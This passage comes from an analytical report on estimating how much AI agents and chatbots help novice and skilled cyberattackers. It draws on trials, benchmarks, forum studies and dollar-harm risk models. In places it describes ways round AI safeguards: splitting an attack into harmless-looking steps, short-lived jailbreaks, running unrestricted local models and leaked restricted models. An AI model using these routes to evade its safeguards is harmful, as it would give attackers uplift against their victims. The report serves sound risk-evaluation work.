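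The hours of work left to the human limit the speed-up, and this limit rises faster as agents take over more of an attack. In the 40-hour example, cutting human work from 33 hours to 32 raises the maximum speed-up from 1.21 times to 1.25, while cutting it from five hours to four raises it from 8 to 10. Some of the remaining time doesn't depend on hacking skill. An attacker may have to wait for an employee to open an email or for an administrator to log in, and a ransomware gang has to negotiate with its victims. Waiting takes little of the attacker's attention, so it limits the speed of one attack more than the number of attacks they can run at once.

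Checking takes less time as agents make fewer mistakes and test more of their own work, but experts will still check when a mistake could expose them or lose them the target. If agents' output grows faster than their reliability, checking could take more of an expert's week. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* describes this problem in software, where the extra code has left a shrinking group of experienced reviewers with more maintenance.

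A test that leaves out some tasks still leaves them out when agents improve. Once the leading models all score near the maximum, you can't tell from their scores which would help an expert most with those tasks.

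## Why an AI that scores low alone can still help a novice

As in the earlier example with ten challenges, an AI that fails one step of every attack can score zero alone and still help a novice who can do that step. The novice can use whatever the AI got right, such as a working script, an explanation of an error message or a suggestion for what to try next. How much this helps depends on which steps the AI gets right and whether the novice can tell when it is wrong.

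### A five-step attack chain

Suppose an AI passes each of the first four steps of an attack with probability 0.9 and the fifth with probability 0.02. A novice passes each of the first four with probability 0.4 and the fifth with probability 0.8. The fifth step might involve clicking through a graphical program, which most people find easy but which ARTEMIS handled badly on the university network. The chances of completing the attack are:

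- AI alone: 0.9⁴ × 0.02 ≈ 1.3%
- novice alone: 0.4⁴ × 0.8 ≈ 2.0%
- each step done by whichever is better at it: 0.9⁴ × 0.8 ≈ 52%

The novice's uplift is about 50 percentage points, from an AI that completes the attack alone about once in 76 attempts.

A low score doesn't guarantee a large uplift, though. An AI that passes every step with probability 0.5 completes the attack 3% of the time, more than twice as often as the first AI. But it is only slightly better than the novice at the first four steps, so the pair succeeds 5% of the time. The first AI helps more because it is good at most of the steps and the novice can do the one it is bad at.

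Some tests record partial progress. AISI counts the steps an agent completes in its ranges. Anthropic describes a benchmark that uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and checks for 16 capabilities in five tiers. But the number of steps an AI completes depends on where in the chain its weakness falls. The AI in the example completes an average of 3.1 steps when the hard step is last, but only 0.08 when it is first, because it then almost never reaches the four steps it is good at. It is equally useful to the novice in both cases. Starting the AI at each step in turn would show what it could contribute.

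The 52% depends on several assumptions, including that the steps are independent, so that passing one doesn't change the chance of passing the next. But novices differ in ability, so someone who passes the first step is probably more likely to pass the second. In the extreme case, 40% of novices would pass all of the first four steps and the other 60% would pass none. Then 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of novices would complete the attack without AI, and the AI would add about 20 percentage points instead of 50.

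The calculation also assumes that the novice can continue from where the AI stops. A novice who hasn't followed the first four steps may not know what the fifth requires. If that halved their chance at the fifth step, the pair would succeed 26% of the time.

### When the novice can't tell good output from bad

The strongest assumption is that the novice always decides correctly whether to do a step themselves or give it to the AI. The AI will probably offer an answer at the fifth step too, and the novice has to know not to use it.

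| What the novice does | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Gives every step to the better partner | 52% |
| Uses the AI's answer at the fifth step half the time | 27% |
| Chooses between the AI and themselves at random at every step | 7% |
| Uses the AI's answer at every step | 1.3% |

A novice who trusts the AI completely does slightly worse than one without it, even though the AI is very good at four of the five steps.

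A novice who can recognise wrong answers has a better than 52% chance of completing the attack, because they can attempt a step themselves when the AI's answer fails. At least one of the two succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.94 at each of the first four steps, and 0.804 at the fifth. The chance of completing the attack is then about 63%, if mistakes don't set the attack back and the novice's failures are independent of the AI's.

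A low-scoring AI is most useful to novices when its failures are obvious. Anyone can see whether a login worked, and a broken script often produces an error message. Other mistakes are harder to notice. In the reverse-engineering study, the AI reported buffer overflows that didn't exist, which misled even three people with some experience.

### Novices with code written by language models

Che and colleagues measured partial progress in a study of script kiddies, low-skilled attackers who run code they couldn't write themselves. They divided eight attack tasks into steps, had experts check that the steps were feasible, and recorded how far each participant got. In 101 attempts by 38 novices, those with code written by mid-2025 language models got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval: 0.16 to 1.71). A trial that counted only completed attacks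 could easily have missed a gain of this size.

Whether the gain would carry over to other tasks is less clear. Participants with the code completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks, which would happen by chance about 3.5% of the time if the code made no difference. But a second analysis, which combined the results task by task, found no significant effect. The estimated chance that a random participant with the code would get further than a random one without it was 59%, with an interval from 46% to 72%, where 50% would mean no effect. Che and colleagues think eight tasks were probably too few.

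Weaker participants seem to have gained the most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since people who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next anyway. The experts' preparation may also have made the code more useful than usual, because a novice working alone has to work out the steps before asking for help with them.

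AISI researchers tried a similar approach with fraud in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026). They split requests for help with romance scams, chief executive impersonation and identity theft into questions that looked harmless, then compared the answers with what a web search would provide. The models gave little practical help. This is compatible with Che and colleagues' result, because the AISI researchers rated text about fraud, whereas Che and colleagues gave people code to run.

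### One novice with an agent

The agent framework CAI, which won the AI event at NeuroGrid, was also used in a much smaller study. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one computer science student who had never entered a CTF. Using CAI, mostly with Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, she solved four of five challenges from the previous year's Austria Cybersecurity Challenge. The researchers compared her with 29 people who had attempted the same challenges and answered a survey.

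On one beginner's challenge, the agent couldn't operate a debugger correctly, so the student worked out the necessary value by hand. As in the five-step example, the agent would probably have failed alone, and a person with modest knowledge supplied what was missing. But she needed seven hours and 19 attempts, while survey respondents who gave a time averaged less than two hours. On the hardest challenge, she took four hours and respondents averaged nearly eight, but only four of them reported attempting it.

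She was also an unusual novice because she had about six years' experience operating and engineering computer systems. Someone without that background might have got stuck when the debugger failed. The student felt her main obstacle at the start was not knowing where to begin, and that the agent gave her an overview and a structure. This sounds like what RAND calls onboarding uplift.

The study can't measure uplift because it has no results for the student working without CAI, or for CAI working without her. The survey respondents can't serve as a control group, because 69% had some experience of using AI in their work. The student is also one of the two authors. The other supervised her thesis and already knew CAI's developers, and Alias Robotics, which makes CAI, provided early access, documentation and support. The flags she captured are real, but she had better help with the software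 than most beginners would, and she co-wrote the favourable account of her own learning.

### Two biology trials

Larger trials in biology have tested novices both on computer tasks and in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of questions and computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval: 2.63 to 6.87). The commentary *Novice Uplift?* gives the accuracy rates as 5% without AI and 17% with it, a gain of about 12 percentage points, so novices with AI still got most of the answers wrong.

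The novices had a large uplift, but the models often did better alone than the novices using them (a positive user elicitation gap). On the tasks where the models beat them, many novices would have done better by submitting a model's answer unchanged. The study had only 57 participants. Ten did many tasks each, alternating between working with and without AI, and the other 47 typically did one.

The laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found no significant gain in completing the main series of tasks. But the group with language models was ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps into which the researchers divided the tasks. Their statistical model gave an 81% to 96% chance, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. As in the script kiddie study, the help was easier to see in the steps than in the final result.

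Novices in the laboratory study also had trouble spotting bad AI output. When they ordered materials for one task, those with AI submitted their first requests sooner than those without it, but requested the correct materials no more often. The models frequently suggested the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals. Refusals don't explain the lack of improvement, because the researchers used models without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests.

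The laboratory trial may be the better guide to hacking, even though hacking, like the first trial, happens at a computer. Every step of an attack has to succeed, as in the laboratory work, whereas a person who gets one biology question wrong can still get the next one right.

### Handing the whole job to an agent

Suppose a newer AI in the five-step example passes the fifth step with probability 0.8, as often as the novice. Its score alone rises from 1.3% to 52%. A novice who always divided the work correctly gains nothing, because that pair already succeeded 52% of the time. Better agents thus give the most help to users with the least judgement. A novice who trusts the AI at every step also goes from a 1.3% chance of success to 52%.

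Delegation, handing the AI a whole task, turns a high score into novice uplift. On a task that novices can hardly ever complete alone, their uplift is roughly the agent's score minus the user elicitation gap. That gap is close to zero if directing the agent takes no expertise. RAND's Claude Code run offers some support for this, although researchers rather than novices gave the instructions. Novices at TribeCTF often failed when they delegated with poor prompts, so delegation alone doesn't remove the gap.

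Anthropic reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) that engineers at the company with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find remote code execution vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. They left it running overnight and found a complete, working exploit in the morning. The engineers didn't need to judge the model's reasoning, because they could see whether the exploit worked.

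The statement is evidence about T, people using the model, which RAND's run didn't provide. But Carlini and colleagues don't say how many engineers tried, how often they failed or which programs they attacked. Engineers without formal security training can still know a great deal about software, and those at an AI company have probably had a lot of practice directing models. The claim is believable for technically skilled people outside security, but it is much weaker evidence about someone who has never used a command line.

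Carlini and colleagues describe using a method for their own searches that needs little skill from the user once it is set up. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, started Claude Code with a paragraph that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability, and let it work. For large searches, they ran many copies on different files and had another copy of the model discard unimportant findings. They don't say whether the untrained engineers used the same setup, which a novice elsewhere would have to build or obtain.

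Searching on this scale also costs money. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and found several dozen problems. The run that found the most serious one cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. A novice with a smaller budget could look for easier flaws in less thoroughly checked software.

The same request would probably have failed with the previous model, Opus 4.6. On vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. An engineer who gave that job to Opus 4.6 would nearly always have ended up without a working exploit, and might have needed an expert's help to use its partial results.

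An exploit is only part of an attack. The attacker also has to find a target that runs the vulnerable software, reach it over the network and avoid being caught. An agent may be able to help with those jobs too, but Anthropic's account of its engineers covers only the exploit.

### Safeguards and restricted access

A model's score can overstate how much it helps a novice if the novice can't use the model as tested. AISI switched off safeguards when it tested agents on Zero Energy, and at first only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview.

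Companies can also release one model in several forms. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from general release and sold the public Fable 5, which has safeguards but uses the same underlying model. At launch, Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model, would search source code for vulnerabilities, but its filters blocked penetration testing and writing exploits. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request went to the older Opus 4.8. Companies and researchers who passed Anthropic's checks could get a less restricted version.

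Safeguards can reduce uplift by blocking only part of an attack. If the AI in the five-step example refuses to help with one of the first four steps, the novice has to attempt that step alone, and the pair's chance of success falls from 52% to 23%. An expert would lose much less, because they could probably do the step themselves.

Researchers disagree about how often safeguards stop novices in practice. In the computer-based biology trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information. Che and colleagues found that models rarely refused when they received an attack one step at a time, though the same models identified the danger when asked about it separately. But dividing an attack into harmless-looking steps takes some knowledge of how the attack works, which many novices lack.

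Criminals report more trouble getting round safeguards. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied discussions of AI on cybercrime forums. Users complained that from late 2024, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) became harder to find and often worked for only a few days or a week. The researchers concluded that safeguards cause enough difficulty to limit large-scale use, although determined people get round them.

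Attackers can avoid the restrictions by running a model on their own computers. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that safeguards will fail in the long term because people will share unrestricted open models like hacking tools, and claims that such models are already as good as the leading ones. At least until the end of 2025, however, forum users who tried offline models found them slow, demanding on hardware and much less useful than commercial ones. Even if open models lag behind, they will eventually reach the level of today's restricted models, so restricting the best models may only delay novices' uplift. Restricted models can also leak, and VKTR describes concerns about unauthorised access to Mythos Preview.

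### Tools that unskilled attackers already have

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful uplift as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools enable. For an unskilled attacker, those tools include scripts, exploits and even whole attacks that other criminals sell or give away. If a ready-made script gives the novice in the five-step example a 90% chance of passing each of the first four steps, the novice succeeds 52% of the time without AI, and the AI adds nothing.

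Hughes and colleagues think most low-skilled cybercriminals are in roughly this situation. From a collection of more than 100 million posts, they selected almost 98,000 AI-related threads from November 2022 to December 2025 and closely analysed about 3,200 of the threads. Beginners got little out of AI coding help compared with ready-made scripts. Most of the people who benefited already knew how to program. They used chatbots in place of web searches and reference sheets, largely for ordinary programming and often for legitimate jobs or hobbies. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new vulnerability.

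The forum posts suggest that beginners couldn't tell good output from bad, the problem described in the table above. One user warned that without a basic understanding of code, you won't know which part is broken and will struggle even to ask the chatbot to fix it. Many newcomers also wanted to learn from other people and belong to a community, which a chatbot doesn't offer.

A later sample, running to 10 July 2026, shows much wider use of Claude. People still used it mostly for general programming in support of illegal businesses, and newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful without expertise. Those who discussed agents mainly used them for routine administration and running automated accounts.

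This is good evidence that chatbots did not turn large numbers of forum users into capable hackers by the end of 2025, but weaker evidence about agents. Opus 4.6, one of the models in RAND's Claude Code run, came out in February 2026, and the researchers read only 575 threads for the later period. They also studied forums that anyone can join, so they couldn't see closed groups, and people with a profitable method may keep it to themselves.

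Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were helping many people, sellers would be advertising new tools and users would be sharing guides. That is a strong argument about chatbots, which need careful prompting, but it may not hold for an agent that works from a plain request, because there is little to package or teach. A novice would want to buy access to such an agent, and forum users did trade in accounts for the main AI services, though it is unclear from the demand what people used them for. The attacker whose files OALABS recovered had taken over other people's installations instead.

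Ready-made tools also have gaps. According to Hughes and colleagues, sellers often give a script away once it has become less effective. Sperisen and colleagues note that script kiddies used to depend on more skilled programmers to prepare code even for known vulnerabilities, whereas Claude Code can write and run it on demand. AI would then add little when a free script already works against the target, and potentially a lot when nobody has published one.

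Hughes and colleagues argue that technical skill matters less to most criminal businesses than organising the work, dealing with customers and turning the proceeds into usable money. If so, AI could help novices break into many more systems without a matching rise in profitable crime. But someone who only wants to damage a target can skip most of that work, so forums devoted largely to making money are a poor guide to how much AI helps such attackers.

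## How developers and risk modellers turn scores into estimates of uplift

A developer deciding whether to release a model usually has many autonomous scores but no results from people using the model. To estimate how much it would help attackers, the developer has to infer T − H, the gain to a person, from A, the AI's result alone. Researchers have tried treating the score itself as uplift, working out which expensive parts of an attack an AI could take over, and converting benchmark results into estimates of the number of attacks and the damage in dollars.

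### Agents' scores reported as uplift

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes the simplest approach. This Shanghai AI Laboratory report covers 13 models and divides hacking risk into "uplift", where AI helps a person attack, and "autonomy", where AI carries out the whole attack. The researchers measured uplift by running agents on CTF challenges from Cybench, and autonomy by running agents in 32 simulated environments that call for a longer attack. Nobody worked with the AI in either test, so the difference between them is the length and realism of the tasks.

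Liu and colleagues argue that CTF challenges match the separate technical skills an attack requires, and so measure precisely what a user gains. It is reasonable to say that the challenges match those skills, and an agent's results in cryptography or web attacks do indicate which jobs a user might hand over. But the results measure only what the agent achieves alone, and uplift also depends on the user.

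The score could still rank models by uplift under one condition. Let G be the user elicitation gap, A − T. When the same people use two models, H is the same for both and cancels out:

difference in uplift = (A₂ − A₁) − (G₂ − G₁)

A model that scores ten points higher gives ten points more uplift only if the gap stays the same. Estimating the size of the uplift, and not just the ranking, also requires H.

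The agents' failures are a reason to doubt that the gap stays the same. Liu and colleagues report that agents tended to solve a challenge on the first try or not at all, because they failed to debug or change strategy after an error. A user who can read an error message and suggest another approach could rescue some of those runs. If the next model corrects its own errors, its score will rise sharply, but this user's results will improve less than the score does, because they were already correcting the errors by hand. A user who couldn't correct them will gain more.

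The method also stops working when models reach the top of the scale, because a later model could help attackers more but couldn't score any higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model solved all 35 Cybench challenges in the test in all ten attempts. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative about the best models.

### What each step costs the attacker

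*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, starts from attacks instead of an existing benchmark. The researchers used more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with incident databases and expert advice, to choose typical kinds of attack. These include phishing, malware, denial of service (making a service unavailable, often by flooding it with traffic) and attacks through previously unknown flaws. The paper gives the total as seven kinds but describes six.

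For each kind of attack, the researchers looked for bottlenecks, the stages attackers find hardest. They judged difficulty by the time, labour and knowledge a stage requires, and by how hard it is to repeat against more targets. They then worked with outside organisations to write 50 new challenges aimed at the bottlenecks.

Cost matters because an attacker who could succeed may decide that the attack isn't worth the expense. Suppose an attack brings in $50,000 when it works, works one time in ten, and takes $8,000 of labour, including $5,000 to write an exploit. The attacker would make $5,000 on average, which is $3,000 less than the attack costs. An AI that cuts the cost of the exploit to $500 lowers the total to $3,500 and makes the attack profitable. There would then be more attacks, but a trial that measured only the success rate would show no uplift, because the rate is still one in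 ten. An AI that did all the work except the exploit for free would only lower the total to $5,000, where the attacker breaks even.

An agent's success rate can be converted into a cost with two more numbers. Let h be the hours a person needs for a step, p the agent's chance of completing it, and a the hours of attention that one attempt by the agent takes. A person who tries the agent once, and does the step by hand if it fails, spends a + (1 − p)h hours on average. The saving is:

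ph − a

In one challenge, the agent had to search a large file system while avoiding detection by a monitoring program. It succeeded in 50% of attempts when it had full information about the detection method and in 5% when it had none. If the step takes ten hours by hand, trying the agent first saves time on average as long as an attempt takes less than five hours of the attacker's attention with full information, or less than half an hour with none. A failed attempt that set off an alarm would do the attacker far more harm than the lost time.

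The difference between 50% and 5% also suggests how a skilled user could help the agent. A skilled attacker could find out what monitoring a company uses and tell the agent, while a novice may not know to look. Rodriguez and colleagues didn't test this with people.

Their framework does allow for such tests, for example by measuring how quickly a person using the AI completes a step compared with people or tools without it. The researchers propose combining the framework's measures into one score for the change in attackers' costs, much as statisticians track inflation through the price of a basket of goods. In the published evaluation, however, they tested only an agent based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, with up to 30 commands per attempt. It succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts and solved 12 of the 50 challenges at least once. It solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection and related skills,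 but only about 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities.

These are success rates, which can't be converted into a cost without h and a. Inferring uplift from them assumes that an agent that solves a bottleneck challenge would make the same stage of a real attack cheaper for a person, and that the researchers found the right bottlenecks. The 12,000 recorded attempts show where attackers asked AI for help, which may not be where it would save them the most.

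Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could neither carry out a whole attack nor significantly help with high-impact ones. The second claim is about T, which they didn't measure. It is probably right for skilled attackers, because the agent solved only four of 28 medium challenges and, by the paper's count, none of the 12 hard ones. However, the paper's list of successes includes one hard challenge, solved in 10% of attempts. The claim is less certain for novices, because the agent solved six of the eight easy challenges.

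### From a benchmark to dollars of damage

An attacker's costs affect how many attacks take place, but Rodriguez and colleagues didn't estimate that number. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did so in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI. They modelled nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each one:

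yearly harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

They break an attack into steps from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue and assume that it succeeds only if every step does. They estimate each step's chance of success given that the previous step worked, then multiply these chances to get the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

In the scenario Murray and colleagues publish in most detail, criminal groups of about ten skilled people attack small and medium-sized businesses. They break in through internet-facing software, copy the company's data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. The first column of the table below gives the estimates without AI. Ten groups each make 200 attacks a year, and 6.4% succeed, which gives 128 successful attacks. Each successful attack costs the victim $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, assuming 30% of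 victims pay about $550,000. The total is about $104 million a year (Murray and colleagues round the harm per attack down and get $102 million).

Some of these inputs are rough. The figure of 200 attacks is a compromise between three estimates: 150 based on how much work a group can do, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on how many ransoms a group needs to stay motivated. The two higher estimates assume that about 10% of attacks succeed. At the model's success rate of 6.4%, they would be roughly 550 and 625, so the estimate without AI could be about three times too low.

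To account for AI, the researchers told experts which benchmark tasks a model could solve and asked what each number would become. They used Cybench for some factors and BountyBench, a set of tasks based on real vulnerabilities, for others. Each scenario required 50 estimates from every expert in each of two rounds. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine assessed only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented experts. They also gave these simulated experts the ransomware scenario, and the table's other two columns show their most likely values for it.

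| | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Four other steps combined | 59% | 61% | 62% |
| **Chance of success** | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
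| Groups | 10 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Harm per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| **Harm per year** | $104m | about $260m | about $590m |

With the AI of October 2025, yearly harm is about 2.5 times as high as without AI. Most of the increase comes from the chance of success, which rises by 70%. No single step improves by more than 11 percentage points, but the small gains compound because an attacker must succeed at every step.

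The totals and the with-AI success rates in the table come from multiplying the most likely values, as Murray and colleagues did for the case without AI. This shows how the parts combine, but they warn that it isn't a sound way to combine uncertain estimates from several experts, so they ran 100,000 simulations instead. For the AI of October 2025, estimates from simulated experts put yearly harm between $9 million and $1.7 billion (5th to 95th percentile). The most likely total was $103 million, almost the same as the estimate without AI. This doesn't mean AI adds nothing, because the simulated totals have a long upper tail, which makes their average much higher than their most likely value.

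The human experts expected a much larger increase than the simulated experts did, more than ten times as large in some comparisons. The two groups gave similar probabilities that a step would work, within 6% of each other on average. They differed most on quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage, where the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower.

In two of the nine scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated harm fell when attackers had the AI of October 2025. Murray and colleagues partly attribute this to how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. The estimates without AI allowed for a small chance of very high values, which raised the average. For attackers with AI, the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges, so the average could fall even if they thought AI made little difference. They also suggested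 that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. This is possible, but hard to separate from the statistical effect.

### What a trial with people could check

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect a benchmark score to any of the numbers in their model. They rely on the experts' judgement of how much an AI that can solve a particular task would help a criminal. Some of these links are plainly weak. For example, the model uses Cybench as a proxy for success in ransom negotiations, because its cryptography tasks may indicate how well the criminals encrypt the files.

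A randomised trial could test the estimates for individual steps. The simulated experts expect the AI of October 2025 to raise the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 61%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, a trial would need about 310 people with AI and 310 without it, each trying once. To detect the predicted rise in the chance of completing the whole chain, from 6.4% to 11%, it would need nearly 600 in each group. RAND's trial had roughly 40 in each of its four groups, so its mostly statistically insignificant results are compatible with these predictions. A smaller trial could still show that the experts were badly wrong, for instance if AI doubled people's success rate at a step the experts thought would hardly change.

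The participants would also have to resemble the attackers in the scenario. RAND's participants were closer to the amateurs in the phishing scenario than to a skilled ransomware gang. The mapping also rests on the assumption that uplift rises with the benchmark score. To test this, researchers would need to randomly assign participants to models with different scores.

No trial can show how many more criminals would take up ransomware, or how many more companies each would attack. The human and simulated experts disagreed most about these two quantities. Records of real attacks might help, and Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers and threat analysts build a widely accessible database that links misuse of AI to malicious activity. Even with such a database, a rise in attacks after a new model's release could have other causes.

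Murray and colleagues agree that controlled trials would be better evidence where they are feasible. But nobody can recruit a state's espionage unit for one, and a trial can only test AI that already exists, whereas researchers can ask experts about a future model. That advantage may not last long with these benchmarks. Murray and colleagues set the level for October 2025 at 55% of Cybench. Six months later, Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic gave it, so a stronger model could hardly change any estimate that depends on that benchmark.

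The model also assumes that no safeguards restrict attackers' use of the AI and that companies don't respond by improving their security. Both assumptions raise the estimated harm. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions and offer them as a starting point for others to correct.

### Thresholds and the evidence behind them

Developers' safety policies set thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A threshold can describe what the AI does by itself or how much it helps someone. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, defines its chemical and biological thresholds by how much a model helps people. The lower threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons. The higher one is about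 helping expert-backed teams make new weapons.

In the assessment of Mythos Preview, the findings under the policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research. A separate chapter covers hacking but includes no finding on whether the model has crossed a cyber threshold. Anthropic withheld the model from general release largely because of its hacking ability, but states that the policy didn't require this.

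The system card's contents list includes two human uplift trials for biology and none for cyber. In one trial, people wrote a protocol for a challenging virus, and in the other, biologists with PhDs tried to construct catastrophic scenarios. The cyber chapter instead reports what agents did in automated tests and cyber ranges. For example, given descriptions of 1,507 known vulnerabilities in open-source software, Mythos Preview reproduced 83% of them with one attempt at each, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6.

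Liu and colleagues cite Google for their distinction between autonomy and uplift. Google DeepMind's conclusion about Gemini 2.0 Flash covered both whether the model could attack alone and whether it could significantly help with a high-impact attack. But Rodriguez and colleagues answered both questions by testing an agent working alone. So even when a threshold is worded as help to attackers, no one may have measured that help.

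Such a threshold is closer to what matters than one about autonomy, but it has to specify how much help counts, and compared with what. Anthropic found it difficult to specify the amount of help in biology. It says that its higher threshold, read literally, would already cover many models, because they make people more productive in general. It has in mind a much larger change, such as having continuous access to a world-leading expert, and expects to revise the wording. It compares this help with what people could achieve using the tools available in 2023. Keeping that date fixed makes it possible to see the total effect of many small improvements, each of which might look harmless next to the previous model. But the 2023 baseline will become harder to use in trials if people become unwilling to work without recent AI, as METR's programmers did.

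Developers can also set thresholds in money, as Anthropic does when it defines catastrophic risk, for regulatory purposes, partly as $1 billion in financial damage. Neither a benchmark score nor a trial with people can show whether a model crosses that threshold, because the damage also depends on how many people attack and which targets they choose. Estimating the damage therefore requires some version of the calculation by Murray and colleagues, however uncertain the result.

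### Whether scores are enough for a release decision

Scores are quick to obtain and easy to repeat. Google DeepMind's researchers could run their agent 1,270 times and reuse the same challenges on the next model. By contrast, the models in RAND's trial were out of date by the time RAND published the results. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and published the system card six weeks later, on 7 April. A trial on RAND's schedule would have delayed the decision by months.

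However, human trials can fit into a release process, as Anthropic's biology trials did. Because these trials take longer than automated tests, the company ran them on an earlier version of the model, then used the automated results to argue that the final version had comparable abilities. Developers could do the same for hacking by running an occasional trial to measure uplift and using automated test scores to apply the results to later versions. This assumes that versions with equal scores help people equally, an assumption that is weakest when both versions score close to 100%.

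How useful a trial is depends on the score and the decision. If an agent can find and exploit serious flaws with very little guidance, its developer already has good reason to restrict it. Even if most users in a trial failed to get the same results, that would be weak grounds for releasing it to everyone, because a few successful attackers could do great damage. A low score is a weaker reason to release a model than a high score is to restrict it, because a low-scoring model may still give novices uplift. Trials are therefore most useful for models with low or middling scores, and for testing what users can get out of the released version with its safeguards in place.

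Murray and colleagues object to relying on scores for a different reason. They argue that a developer who measures only a model's ability can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are sufficient. Their risk model could help with the first question, even though its estimates range widely. A safeguard that stopped half of all attempts to misuse an AI model would remove roughly half of the harm the AI adds, whether that harm was $10 million or $1 billion. To judge whether the remaining harm is acceptable, the developer would need a much better estimate of the total.

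Aguirre and colleagues want policymakers to require developers to report the uplift their models could provide. They also want evaluators to make studies of people working with AI a standard part of cybersecurity assessments. The reporting requirement could achieve little without these studies, because under the Shanghai report's definition of uplift, a developer could comply by publishing an agent's CTF scores. A stricter rule would make the developer state who used the model, what the comparison group could use instead, and whether the safeguards were on.
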